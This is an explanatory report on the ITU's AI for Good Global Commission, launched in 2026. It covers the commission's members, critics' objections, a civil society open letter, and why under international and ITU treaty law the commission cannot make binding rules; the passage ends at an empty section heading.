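# The AI for Good Global Commission's lack of binding authority

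## What is the AI for Good Global Commission?

The AI for Good Global Commission is a group of 44 founding members who advise on the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). They include company executives, heads of state, government ministers and the heads of international organisations. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, launched the commission in July 2026. Its members meet once a year, study questions that AI raises for public policy, and issue calls to action. They cannot make rules that governments or companies must follow.

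A rule is *binding* when the people or states it addresses are legally obliged to follow it, even if no one can enforce it. A *non-binding* text, such as a recommendation, declaration or pledge, sets expectations without creating a legal duty.

### The ITU and its AI summits

The ITU dates from 1865 and has 194 member states, along with more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. According to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), the agency coordinates the global use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits, sets international technology standards and works to extend internet access. Its secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won a second term in November 2026. The ITU announced the result during its Plenipotentiary Conference, where member states meet as its highest policy-making body.

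AI is a fairly recent addition to this work. The ITU held its first AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017. In her keynote speech at the 2026 summit, *Together for AI for Good*, Bogdan-Martin (2026) traced the idea to a conviction that AI, used responsibly, could help fight hunger, disease and climate change. The summit is part policy conference and part technology fair. In 2026 it included displays of robots and brain-computer interfaces, a youth robotics contest and a film festival. The ITU organises the summit with more than 50 UN partners and the Swiss government (ITU, *From principles to practice*, 2026). The commission held its first meeting as part of the summit's policy track.

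The 2026 summit ran from 7 to 10 July. Together with a parallel UN forum on digital development, it drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries. The ITU already had this large annual gathering of governments and companies, and in July 2026 it added the commission, a small, named group with a standing agenda.

### Launch and leadership

Bogdan-Martin and the two co-chairs, Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, announced the commission's launch on 2 July 2026. The announcement appears in Salesforce's press release *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026), datelined Geneva, which lists all the founding members. The commission first met on 8 July.

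Press reports differ on which of these dates counts as the launch. The Rwandan newspaper The New Times, republished as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), put the "official launch" at the summit on 8 July, where Kagame and Benioff took part in a public conversation that Bogdan-Martin moderated. Umunota's *Kagame launches global AI commission* (2026) gives the same date, which would put the launch after the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of all UN member states that met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It also puts the start of the commission's work after the summit, which cannot be right, since the summit ran until 10 July. The simplest reading is that the commission was launched on 2 July and held its ceremony and first meeting on 8 July. On that reading, it existed on paper before the Global Dialogue opened and first met the day after the Dialogue closed.

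The commission's co-chairs may change, while the ITU stays. Kagame and Benioff serve "an initial term" as co-chairs, according to Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'*. The AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview*, a short document on the commission's purpose, lists Bogdan-Martin as "Permanent Vice-Chair". The ITU also provides the secretariat, the staff who support the commission's work. Kagame has done a very similar job since 2010 as co-chair of the Broadband Commission, an ITU and UNESCO body on internet access that served as the model for this one. Benioff has a commercial interest as well as a public role, because Salesforce sells AI agents, software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf.

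At the launch, Benioff said of the commission, "This is not a regulatory body. This is not a rulemaking body," as KT Press' *'I Thought I Needed a Break'* reported, and he went on to call it a conversation. In remarks on his website, Paul Kagame said that the objective "isn't just to have a conversation" and that whatever the commissioners agreed should lead to practical outcomes. The two statements are compatible, since a group can want results without having any power to order them. But they set different standards for judging the commission later, because a conversation succeeds if the right people turn up and talk, while Kagame's test also requires somebody to act afterwards.

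### What the commission does

On its website, the AI for Good Global Commission groups its work under three verbs: convene, examine and advocate. The fullest account is on its *About Us* page.

*Convene* means bringing together leaders from government, business and international institutions to discuss technical, economic and policy questions about AI. The commissioners do this once a year, at the AI for Good summit. The commission has published two versions of its *About Us* page, and only one lists civil society among the groups to bring together.

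*Examine* refers to the commission's stated plan to study how AI agents and other software interact with people and data along the "AI value chain", the sequence of steps from raw data and computing power to a finished product. The commission intends this work to inform other people's responses to opportunities and risks. It plans to draw on international statistics, scientific research and the history of earlier technologies, and the strategic overview gives social media platform policy as an example.

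Of the commission's activities, *Advocate* comes closest to governing. The commission issues calls to action, each of which pairs a short statement of shared priorities with "concrete initiatives". It might, for instance, ask governments to adopt a policy or companies to pay for a programme, but each government or company decides whether to do so. The commission's *About Us* page and strategic overview contain no voting procedure, no duty on members to report their actions and no penalty for inaction. The Office of the President of Iceland's *No one country or actor can govern artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly describes the commission's task as addressing technical, social and economic issues and making policy recommendations.

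These activities apply to three focus areas, which the commission says it will revisit as the technology changes:

- **AI Trust** concerns public confidence in AI. The commission wants to examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" for responsible development, while leaving room for innovation and economic resilience.
- **AI Access** concerns infrastructure and skills, with particular attention to developing countries. The launch release puts the number of people still offline at 2.2 billion, about a quarter of the world.
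- **AI Impact** concerns the use of AI on global problems. Here the commission hopes to secure joint commitments from governments and companies to spread solutions faster.

Trust is the area where binding rules would matter most. The commission's wording leaves open how much intervention AI needs and who should intervene, so the commission could recommend new laws, industry standards or very little. Access and impact depend more on money, equipment and expertise, which many of the members control. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), published the day before the announcement, predicted that the commission might have the most luck bringing AI to people without internet access, and that "responsible AI" would be harder to put into practice across companies and countries with diverging rules. Benioff told Axios that the group would use its first meeting to look for areas where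 it was well placed to act together. He named infrastructure, trust and safety, and the use of AI in health, education, food security and disaster response.

The strategic overview lists more questions, and more critical ones, than the three headings suggest. They cover the limitations of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), the shortage of reliable data in many languages, and how ready workers are for AI. Other questions include how the concentration of data and computing power in few hands affects AI's development, how societies should respond when AI does harm, and whether reliance on generative AI could weaken human judgment and learning, especially among the young. Several of these questions relate to the business interests of companies on the commission. The document does not assign any question to a particular member or set a deadline for answers.

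After the first meeting, the ITU reported that commissioners had called for urgent action on trust, equitable access and practical AI solutions. These priorities closely match the three focus areas they started with.

### Who the members are

Sorted by the organisation or office beside each name in the launch release, the 44 founding members fall into four groups.

| Type | Number | Organisations or countries |
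|---|---|---|
| Companies | 27 | Accenture, Adecco, Amazon, Anthropic, ArcelorMittal, Bel Group, Bharti Enterprises, Cohere, FedEx, Fusion Fund, FYI.AI, Google, Grab, LSEG, Microsoft, MTN, NVIDIA, Orange, Pfizer, Qualcomm, Reliance Industries, Roche, Sakana AI, Salesforce, Social Capital, Vodafone, ZTE |
| National governments | 8 | Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore, Togo |
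| Intergovernmental organisations | 6 | African Union, ITU, UN Development Programme, UNESCO, World Intellectual Property Organization, World Trade Organization |
| Associations and foundations | 3 | The B Team and IKEA Foundation (one member), GSMA, Human Technology Foundation |

Some of these placements required judgment. Lerato Mataboge holds public office at the African Union, so she is counted under intergovernmental organisations. Fusion Fund and Social Capital are investment firms and are counted as companies. The GSMA, a trade association of mobile network operators, could reasonably go in the company row. Jesper Brodin chairs the B Team, a group of business leaders, and advises the IKEA Foundation. Father Eric Salobir is placed by his role as president of the Human Technology Foundation, though he is also an expert to the Holy See. These choices don't change the overall picture,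 since companies hold 27 of 44 seats (61 per cent) and would still hold 25 without the two investment firms.

The commission has 44 founding members, according to the numbered list in its launch release, the Office of the President of Iceland and Paul Kagame's website. Some reports give a less exact figure. *Another Commission for Global AI Governance* (Munga, 2026) refers to forty members, and *Salesforce CEO Co-Chairs Global AI Commission* (Carey, 2026) uses both "40-member" and "more than 40". These figures probably come from the launch release, which has the phrase "more than 40 Founding Members" above the list. The commission has said that new commissioners will join the founders.

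The discrepancy over Saudi Arabia is harder to explain. Axios named it among the countries whose AI and technology policymakers would take part, alongside Kazakhstan, Namibia, Singapore and Nigeria. The other four have ministers on the published list, but nobody on it represents Saudi Arabia. Axios was writing a day earlier from an advance copy of the announcement, so the membership may have changed before publication. The published list is better evidence of who the founding members were.

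The eight governments make up about 4 per cent of the ITU's membership. Rwanda, Estonia and Iceland are represented by their presidents, and the other five by ministers. Half of the eight are African, and Estonia is the only European Union member state. Neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters, has a government representative. This could limit what a call to action achieves even if the commission is influential, because the governments best placed to impose any new legal requirement on developers would not have taken part in the decision to recommend it.

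Most of the companies are better known for using AI, or for the networks and equipment it runs on, than for building advanced models. The ITU has its roots in telecommunications, and Bharti, MTN, Orange, Reliance and Vodafone have mobile network businesses. Other companies make steel, medicines or cheese. The launch release presents this mixture as an advantage because it connects people who build AI with those who deploy it and those who make policy. Civil society has a much smaller presence. On 9 July, more than 45 organisations and experts asked for strong representation of civil society and academia, according to ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026).

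Several important AI developers have seats on the commission. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a member, as are James Manyika of Google, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon. Two smaller model developers, Cohere and Sakana AI, each have a co-founder on it. Jensen Huang represents NVIDIA, whose chips most of the industry uses to train and run its models.

The list of founding members does not include OpenAI, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral, or DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers. ZTE, the only company on the commission with headquarters in China, mainly makes telecommunications equipment. Companies outside the commission could still sign a call to action, and member companies could decline to. Even if every founding member accepted a voluntary commitment, it would not cover OpenAI or any leading Chinese model developer unless they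 also signed.

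## What did commentators object to in July 2026?

Most of the criticism of the commission in its first month concerned its membership. Two commentators wrote about its lack of legal power, and the question of what it would add to the UN's existing work on AI appeared in two texts. These objections have different remedies. Replacing members would not give the commission legal power, and if it gained that power without new members, the same people would decide how to use it. Neither change would stop the commission from repeating what other bodies already do.

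Axios raised the first doubts in its report of 1 July, and the progressive American news site Common Dreams published an article drawing on it within days. On 6 July Carey assessed the commission for UC Today, a trade publication on workplace technology. Two critical texts came out on 9 July. The Spanish activist website Insurgente published *La Comisión para la IA de la ONU nace con amplia mayoría* (2026), which is a single paragraph, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026) with a coalition of civil society groups and academics.

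Tech Policy Press, a website about technology and democracy, then ran two longer pieces. On 10 July the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker (2026) covered the whole AI for Good summit in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, which included several paragraphs on the commission. In *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, published on 28 July, Jane Munga (2026) asked what the commission could do for African countries. Munga is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former adviser to the Kenyan government.

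| Text | Date in July 2026 | No legal power | Wrong or missing members | Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 1 | No | No | No |
| Common Dreams | Early July | No | Yes: technology executives | No |
| Carey | 6 | Yes | Yes: major governments absent | No |
| Insurgente | 9 | No | Yes: company majority | No |
| ECNL | 9 | No | Yes: civil society and academics absent | Asked the ITU to clarify |
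| Stokel-Walker | 10 | Yes | Yes: civil society, academics, US and China absent | No |
| Munga | 28 | No | No: saw the membership as a strength | Yes |

No commentator made all three objections. Axios made none of them, but doubted that the members could agree, which would be a problem even for a commission with full legal power and a better membership.

### Missing governments

Carey's main objection was that the governments that "really matter" have no seat on the commission. He named the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and argued that together they produce the most advanced AI systems, use them at the largest scale and make the regulatory decisions that affect the whole industry. Of the governments on the commission, he wrote that Rwanda, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo were not driving global AI policy, allowed that Estonia and Singapore might be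 notable inclusions, and did not mention Iceland. Some companies from the four absent jurisdictions are on the commission, but Carey did not think their executives could give its conclusions the authority to carry weight in Washington, Beijing or Brussels.

This argument is strongest for the commission's work on trust, where carrying out a recommendation might require the United States or the European Union to change its laws. It is much weaker for internet access in a country such as Togo. Carey thought the commission could achieve the most in the near term on access, because its telecoms executives, ministers and UN agency heads had spent years on that problem and could measure the gap.

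Carey also cited the Global Partnership on AI, an earlier intergovernmental body that, in his judgment, largely failed even with most of the major powers as members. He concluded that a body without them would find it harder to succeed. But his example also shows that having those governments as members is not enough, so their absence may not decide how well the commission does.

Stokel-Walker pointed out that neither the US nor the Chinese government is on the commission, but he found American corporate power "heavily represented" there. The member list supports this, since 12 of the 27 companies have their headquarters in the United States, even if Accenture is counted as Irish. The Chinese government did take part in the ITU's own summit, where Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, opened a session in the programme on technical standards. Chinese companies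 and institutions were prominent in that programme, which was held one floor below the main stage.

Writers concerned with Africa judged the same list more favourably. *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Sean Whitehead, 2026) presented the eight seats as a gain in the continent's representation. Four African governments, the African Union and the mobile operator MTN account for six. The count also includes Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala of the World Trade Organization and Khaled El-Enany of UNESCO, who are Nigerian and Egyptian but sit on the commission as heads of international organisations. Munga wrote that Africa had the largest contingent of policymakers on the commission and that its members could coordinate to shape the agenda. She also saw an advantage in the membership of Vodafone and Orange, which have large African operations.

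Carey and Munga reach opposite verdicts because they want different things from the commission. Carey asks whether it could influence the rules for advanced AI, which depends on a few powerful governments. Munga asks whether it could help African countries use AI, and a Nigerian minister and the head of MTN are more useful for that than an official from Brussels.

### The company majority

Common Dreams described the commission as "full of Big Tech executives" and predicted that it might meet with scepticism or even a backlash. It cited recent polls in which Americans expressed limited confidence in large technology companies, opposition to new data centres near their homes and worry about politicians' closeness to the industry. The polls did not cover the commission, so the prediction is a guess about how people would react if they heard of it. The article also relied on the partial list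 of members in Axios, which named leaders from six technology companies but nobody from the steel, food or medicine businesses that also have seats. Companies hold a majority on the full list, but only a few of them are "Big Tech".

Insurgente counted the company seats correctly and added that various organisations feared large technology companies would control future regulation of their sector. The article did not name the organisations, so it is weak evidence that anyone held this view.

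The commission cannot regulate anything, so any control it gave companies over AI rules would have to be indirect. It plans to examine how much intervention AI needs and who should intervene. Through that work, Microsoft, Google and other developers on the commission would help advise governments on regulating the developers' own products. Governments could reject this advice more easily than a binding rule, so anyone who worries about company influence has a reason to prefer that the commission, with its present members, has no legal power.

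### The open letter

The fullest objection came from civil society groups, which are independent of government and business. The open letter lists 37 organisations and 11 individuals as signatories, though two of the organisations, Amaranta and ONG Amaranta Chile, appear to be the same group. The signatories include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Committee to Protect Journalists. Many others work in Africa, Asia or Latin America, including KICTANet in Kenya, IT for Change in India and Data Privacy Brasil. David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, signed as an individual.

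The spread of countries matters because the ITU and the co-chairs had presented the commission as a way of "ensuring the participation of developing countries", in the words of Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026). Several developing countries have a minister or president on the commission, but the letter shows that organisations based in some of the same regions did not think government seats were enough.

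The signatories welcomed the ITU's leadership on AI and thanked the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue for including civil society. But they objected that civil society and academics seemed to have no real place among the commission's members or in how it is run.

The signatories argued that a commission of governments, companies and international organisations is hard to reconcile with the ITU's own history. The ITU is one of the UN agencies responsible for carrying forward the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development that began more than twenty years ago. WSIS established the *multistakeholder* model of internet governance, in which companies, technical experts, academics and civil society take part alongside governments. The signatories cited principles from NetMundial, a 2014 conference on internet governance, to show that this model requires meaningful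 and accountable participation by all of these groups.

The letter's signatories also argue that the missing groups, civil society and academics, know about AI's effects on matters such as privacy, labour protections, children's rights and the environment. They say these groups often connect international policymakers with the communities that a technology affects most. They predict that AI governance will be less trusted and less effective without these groups.

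The argument from the ITU's history is the stronger of the two, because the commission calls itself a "multistakeholder group" and so invites comparison with that model. The prediction about effectiveness is plausible, but the signatories gave no example of a similar body that failed because it left civil society out. An opponent could answer that a larger and more varied group would find it harder to agree. The signatories, however, wrote that multistakeholder bodies are valuable because they manage disagreement in the open, which makes the results more durable.

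They made three requests of the ITU:

- to provide for independent civil society and academic participation within the commission itself
- to set up structured ways for civil society expertise to inform its work on an ongoing basis
- to clarify how the commission relates to the Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and other UN initiatives

They also offered to meet Bogdan-Martin in Geneva that week. They did not ask for the commission to have the power to make rules.

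Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who works on child safety, was one of the signatories. She told Stokel-Walker that organisations working on the ground, often with marginalised or vulnerable people, are the "quickest to hear the voices" of those whom AI affects. On this view, leaving them out deprives the commission of early warning when AI does harm. For example, the commission plans to study how generative AI could affect young people's judgment and learning, but no founding member represents a children's organisation.

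Giulio Coppi, senior humanitarian officer at the digital rights group Access Now, criticised the AI for Good summit more than the commission. He told Stokel-Walker that the Global Dialogue had raised the alarm about AI's humanitarian risks, and that the summit had then spent the week listening to the industry's idea of what "good" means. Access Now, which did not sign the letter, planned its own "Not AI for Good" summit for the following week. Coppi's criticism matters for the commission because the commission meets at the summit. If he is right that industry sets the tone there, civil society groups in the audience would have little influence on the commissioners.

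### How complete is the exclusion?

Stokel-Walker wrote that civil society and academic voices were missing from the commission. That is accurate for academics, since none of the 44 founding members is listed as representing a university, but slightly too strong for civil society. Three members come from associations and foundations, though two of these, the GSMA and the B Team, are business groups. Father Eric Salobir's Human Technology Foundation is the closest to what the signatories had in mind. The letter refers at one point to the "limited presence" of civil society, which allows for these members.

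Presidents and ministers arguably already speak for the public. Benioff told Axios that the commission would include people who "represent communities", and elected leaders have a better formal claim to do so than a campaign group. But a government can itself misuse AI, for example to track its critics, a harm that Munga mentioned. A minister is then a poor substitute for an independent organisation that would report the misuse.

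Civil society did take part in the week's events, as ITU reported when the summit closed and Livingstone acknowledged. ITU also has civil society organisations and universities among its members. The signatories had anticipated this reply, complaining that organisers too often invite civil society to observe, or to comment once the priorities are set. Being one of 12,000 participants gives an organisation no say over what the commission studies or recommends.

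### The change to the commission's website

On 30 June, two days before the launch, the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* page said the commission brought together leaders from "government, business, civil society, and international institutions". By 19 August, the commission had removed only civil society from that list and had added that new commissioners "are set to join", which would broaden the range of expertise and "stakeholder perspectives". Both versions call the commission multistakeholder.

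It is unclear from the timing whether the deletion was a response to the letter. The launch release of 2 July had already described the commission as a group of leaders from government, business and international organisations, a week before ECNL published the letter. Someone may have corrected the web page to match the release and the membership. The June wording still supports the signatories' case, because the commission had publicly described itself as including civil society before the launch and then announced a membership with almost none.

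The promise of new commissioners, which was on the AI for Good Global Commission's home page by 11 August, is the closest thing to an official answer. It could lead to the seats that the signatories requested, since "stakeholder perspectives" is a common phrase for views from outside government. But the promise gives no number or date. It also does not mention civil society or academia, so appointing more executives would fulfil it too. The ITU does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter or announced any further appointments.

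### Duplication

Munga objected that the commission had entered a "crowded field". She named the Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and WSIS, which all met in Geneva in the same month with agendas close to the commission's. She questioned what the commission could deliver that these bodies could not.

The signatories of the open letter asked something similar because, they wrote, they needed to understand how the various processes fit together to engage with them strategically. Unlike governments and large companies, which can send people to every meeting, a small digital rights group has to choose which ones to attend.

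The AI for Good Global Commission's official reply, in the strategic overview, is that its work "will complement" the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The overview does not divide the work among the three bodies, and Munga wrote that it remained to be seen how the commission would complement the other two in practice. She suggested that it could take the risks and opportunities in the panel's annual report and work out what governments and companies should do about them.

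Munga hardly discussed legal power, because the African needs she described require money that a binding rule from the commission would not supply. Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity, and only 5 per cent of its AI specialists can get the computing power they need. About 53 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity. African leaders have proposed a $60 billion fund for AI, but it has not yet started, and the African Development Bank estimates that the continent's infrastructure spending falls short by at least $68 billion a year. The commission's company members might help to raise money, which Munga saw as one of the commission's main opportunities.

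She did think AI needs binding law, but she expected it to come from national governments. Nigeria, for example, is developing an AI law. She saw the commission's role as promoting standards and working with the organisations that write them.

### Legal power

Carey wrote that "on first glance" the commission had "no regulatory authority, no enforcement mechanism, and no binding mandate". The first two phrases mean that it cannot make rules or punish anyone who breaks them. "No binding mandate" could mean either that nobody has to follow the commission's conclusions or that nothing obliges the commission to produce results. Both are true under the commission's published arrangements.

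Nobody disputed that the commission lacked binding authority. Two days after Carey's article, Benioff said publicly that it was not a rulemaking body. Stokel-Walker described its mandate as "deliberately practical rather than regulatory". The commission's founders never said that it would regulate, so it is unfair to accuse it of failing to do so, but it is still open to question whether the world needed a body of this kind. Introducing the Scientific Panel's first report on 1 July, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had warned that governments and people would have less say over AI the longer it advanced without shared rules. He was not criticising the commission. But if shared rules are urgent, it is reasonable to ask why several heads of state and 27 companies should give their attention to a body that cannot write them.

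Neither Carey nor Stokel-Walker thought the lack of legal power made the commission useless. Carey argued that senior people can change policy by consistently influencing how others see an issue. He expected the commission's value to depend on whether it produced "commitments with names and deadlines attached to them" and whether the major governments eventually joined.

Stokel-Walker wrote that the commission "can't make rules", but that it can make life harder for companies and states that want to set global standards on their own. In support, he cited Philippe Metzger, secretary-general of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a technical standards body, who said that international standards give a company credibility and access to markets. A company that ignored them might lose business.

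This argument has a gap, because the commission does not write technical standards. It could have the effect Stokel-Walker described only if its calls to action persuaded governments or customers to favour other bodies' standards. He gave no example of this, and the commission had only just held its first meeting. He also called its influence uncertain, and reported the view of the ITU's deputy secretary-general, Tomas Lamanauskas, that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

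Axios expected the commission to struggle even to set "cohesive, concrete goals", because governments are far apart on how to regulate AI and many want *digital sovereignty*, meaning control over the data, infrastructure and rules within their own borders. Carey made much the same point five days later, but he quoted from Axios' report, so his judgment was not independent of it.

Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told the summit audience that agreement among the UN's 193 member states was "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker reported. The commission has only eight governments to satisfy, which should make agreement easier, but whatever they agree on has the support of very few countries.

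Neither Carey nor Stokel-Walker examined the law behind the commission's position. Carey inferred its advisory role from its stated aim to "identify practical pathways", and Stokel-Walker did not explain what prevents it from making rules. Their conclusion fits the commission's documents, but neither asked whether the ITU could have given the commission the power to make rules.

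## What makes an international rule binding, and could the commission make one?

The ITU could not have given the commission power to make binding rules when it launched the group in July 2026. Its secretary-general has no such power, and neither does the ITU Council, the 48 member states that govern the organisation between Plenipotentiary Conferences. Governments would first have had to create the power by amending the ITU's Constitution or agreeing a separate treaty.

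### Consent and delegated power

A state usually takes on an international legal duty by agreeing to it, most often in a treaty, because no parliament legislates for every country. The main rules on treaties are themselves in a treaty, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. Under Article 26, every treaty in force "is binding upon the parties to it", and they must carry it out in good faith. Article 27 prevents a state from using its national law to justify breaking a treaty.

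A pledge by companies cannot be a treaty in this sense, because companies are not states. A declaration by governments is a treaty only if they intend it to create legal duties, and they often show their intention through the form of the text. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, give the example of the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement on security in Europe. Its parties made clear that they did not mean it to be a treaty by specifying that it could not be registered with the UN as one.

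States can also agree in a treaty to let an organisation make decisions that bind them later. *The Concept of International Delegation* treats this as a grant of authority by two or more states. Through such a grant, a government can be bound by a decision it had no vote on. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, for example, all UN members agree to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, which has only 15 members. In 2001 the Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime. It uses such powers to deal with threats to international peace, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

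The General Assembly includes every UN member. It can bind them on some internal matters, such as their shares of the UN budget, but on most subjects the Charter lets it only discuss and recommend. Abbott and colleagues point out that many Assembly declarations use the language of duty anyway. These declarations can lead to law if states later put their contents into a treaty or come to follow them as a legal obligation. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was aspirational, but states later wrote many of its principles into a binding covenant.

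### The ITU's binding rules

The ITU has long had this kind of rule-making power. Article 4 of its Constitution, itself a treaty, lists the organisation's legal instruments: the Constitution, a Convention that supplements it, and the Administrative Regulations. The Administrative Regulations consist of the International Telecommunication Regulations, which set general principles for international telecommunication services, and the Radio Regulations, which govern the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Article 4 makes both binding on all member states.

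The duties fall on governments first. Under Article 6, a member state must follow the rules in its own stations and impose them on the operators it authorises that provide international services or could cause harmful interference abroad. A satellite company must therefore normally comply with the Radio Regulations as a condition of its national licence.

World conferences of member states revise the regulations, under Article 13 for radio and Article 25 for telecommunications. But a majority at a conference cannot simply impose a revision on everyone else. Article 54 sets out how each state consents:

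- A revision enters into force only for states that have told the ITU they agree to be bound by it.
- A state that signs the revision but has not yet given its answer applies it provisionally, unless it objected to doing so when it signed.
- If that state still has not answered after 36 months, the ITU treats it as having consented.

A state can also attach reservations, which exclude or limit particular duties. The 36-month rule is unusual because silence counts as consent, but the state has already accepted this procedure by joining the ITU and has signed the revision.

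The list in Article 4 does not include resolutions or ITU Recommendations. Resolutions of the Plenipotentiary Conference mainly direct the ITU itself. For instance, ITU (2025) describes the organisation's AI programme as "guided by" the conference's Resolution 214. Governments therefore have reason to argue over the wording, and CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution* describes a US proposal to prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. But a resolution directing ITU staff to work on AI regulation would not oblige a government to regulate or a company to test anything.

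ITU Recommendations are technical standards, which nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. Under Article 3, companies that belong to one of the ITU's sectors can help adopt them, but only member states can vote at the conferences that revise the regulations. The ITU has over 470 AI standards and related publications finished or in development, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). These non-treaty documents are its main written output on AI.

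The ITU's treaty powers might not cover AI models in any case. Its Constitution defines telecommunication as the transmission, emission or reception of signals, writing, images, sounds or other information by wire, radio or similar systems. A conference could probably regulate how an AI system operates a radio transmitter. A rule requiring safety tests before a chatbot's release would have much less to do with transmitting signals, even though people use the chatbot over a network. A government that opposed such a rule would have a good argument that the conference had exceeded its powers.

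### How governments could change this

Governments could in principle give the commission power over AI by amending the Constitution, and Article 55 lets any member state propose an amendment. The proposal must reach the secretary-general at least eight months before a Plenipotentiary Conference opens. The deadline for the November 2026 conference fell in March, about four months before the commission's launch. The next regular conference is due in 2030, although two-thirds of member states could request an extraordinary one sooner.

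An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of the delegations accredited to the conference and entitled to vote. Gibson (2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*) reports that 179 member states attended the 2026 conference. If all of them could vote, an amendment would have needed 120 votes.

Even if an amendment wins the vote, it takes effect only among the states that ratify it. Suppose 120 governments voted for and ratified an amendment letting the commission regulate AI, but the United States and China declined to ratify it. The commission would have legal power over those 120 governments, but not over the two with the most influence on leading AI developers.

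### The commission's legal position

No public decision by the ITU's member states appears to have created the commission or approved terms of reference for it. The nearest equivalent, the commission's strategic overview, cites no resolution or treaty article.

The Council had a chance to discuss the plan when it met from 28 April to 8 May 2026. In a report on AI dated 30 March, which followed a review of more than 100 ITU activities, the secretary-general did not mention the commission and asked the Council only "to note the document". The agenda in ITU's *Inaugural Plenary Meeting* (2026) has no item on the commission. In its summary of the session, ITU (2026) reported that the Council noted the AI report and set aside some of the previous year's savings for short-term staff on AI for Good and other initiatives. ITU reported no decision on the commission.

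The Council met again on 25 August, after the launch, but the agenda focused on whether Qatar could host the Plenipotentiary Conference, according to *ITU Council Holds Extraordinary Session* (2026) by the RCC, a regional telecommunications organisation. Delegates may have discussed the commission in a meeting whose minutes are not public. For example, only people with an account on the ITU's members' system can read its *Provisional Summary Record of the first Plenary meeting* (2026).

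The lack of a public decision affects accountability more than legal power. Article 1 of the Constitution allows the ITU to carry out studies and promote the participation of outside organisations, which seems broad enough to cover an advisory group. Council approval could have given member states more say over the group's purpose and budget. But the Council has only the powers that the Plenipotentiary Conference gives it, and these do not include making treaty rules.

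The table compares the commission with a World Radiocommunication Conference, the meeting that revises the Radio Regulations.

| Test | The commission | World Radiocommunication Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | No treaty or public founding decision | ITU Constitution |
| Power to make binding rules | None | Can revise the Radio Regulations |
| Participants | Named executives, presidents, ministers and heads of organisations | Delegations of member states |
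| Voting | No published rule | One vote per member state |
| Output | Calls to action | Treaty rules for states that consent |
| Monitoring | No published procedure | States inform one another of infringements |
| Sanctions | None | No automatic penalty for breaking a radio rule |

The row on participants needs a qualification because they include three presidents. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, a head of state can conclude a treaty without producing written authority from the government. Heads of government and foreign ministers can do the same, but a technology minister would normally need written authority. If the presidents of Rwanda, Estonia and Iceland signed a text at a commission meeting and intended it to create legal duties between their countries, the text could be a treaty.

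The members who could make a treaty get that power from their government offices, so they could use it without the commission. A treaty between them would bind their three countries but none of the companies taking part. A short call to action is also an unlikely form for a treaty.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues, a group of political scientists and international lawyers, assess an arrangement on three dimensions rather than with a yes-or-no test. *Obligation* is how strongly a rule legally binds those it addresses. *Precision* is how clearly it specifies what they must do, and *delegation* is how much authority they have given a third party to apply or interpret the rule or settle disputes about it. Each can be high or low independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear weapons tests, for example, is binding and quite precise but delegates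 almost no authority.

On this scale, the Radio Regulations rate high on obligation. They are also precise, because governments and operators need specific rules on frequencies to avoid interfering with one another. They delegate a moderate amount of authority. The Radio Regulations Board, whose elected members must act independently of their governments, approves the detailed procedures for registering frequencies. If governments continue to disagree with those procedures, the question goes to the next World Radiocommunication Conference, so states keep the final decision.

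The commission is low on obligation, delegation and precision. Its calls create no legal obligation, and no government has authorised it to interpret rules or settle disputes. The call for urgent action that the ITU reported after the first meeting did not specify who should do what by when. Abbott and colleagues give the Group of Seven, a forum of large advanced economies, as an example of an arrangement that is also low on all three. Unlike the commission, however, the Group of Seven consists of governments that can change their own laws.

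The commission could make its calls more precise without anyone's permission. It could name particular tests, say which models should undergo them and set a date, but the calls would still not be binding. Governments similarly adopted detailed principles on managing forests in 1992 under a title that began "Non-Legally Binding". More precise calls would make it easier to check whether companies had done what the commission asked.

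Abbott and colleagues class UN specialised agencies, such as the ITU, as low on obligation and precision and moderate on delegation. That fits the ITU's advice and training programmes but not the Radio Regulations. Because the same organisation can run both a strict treaty system and a discussion group, the ITU's name on the commission is weak evidence of the legal force of its work. A low score also doesn't settle whether the commission is useful, since Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance out of their definition and don't claim that more legalised arrangements are always better.

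### A worked example: testing AI models before release

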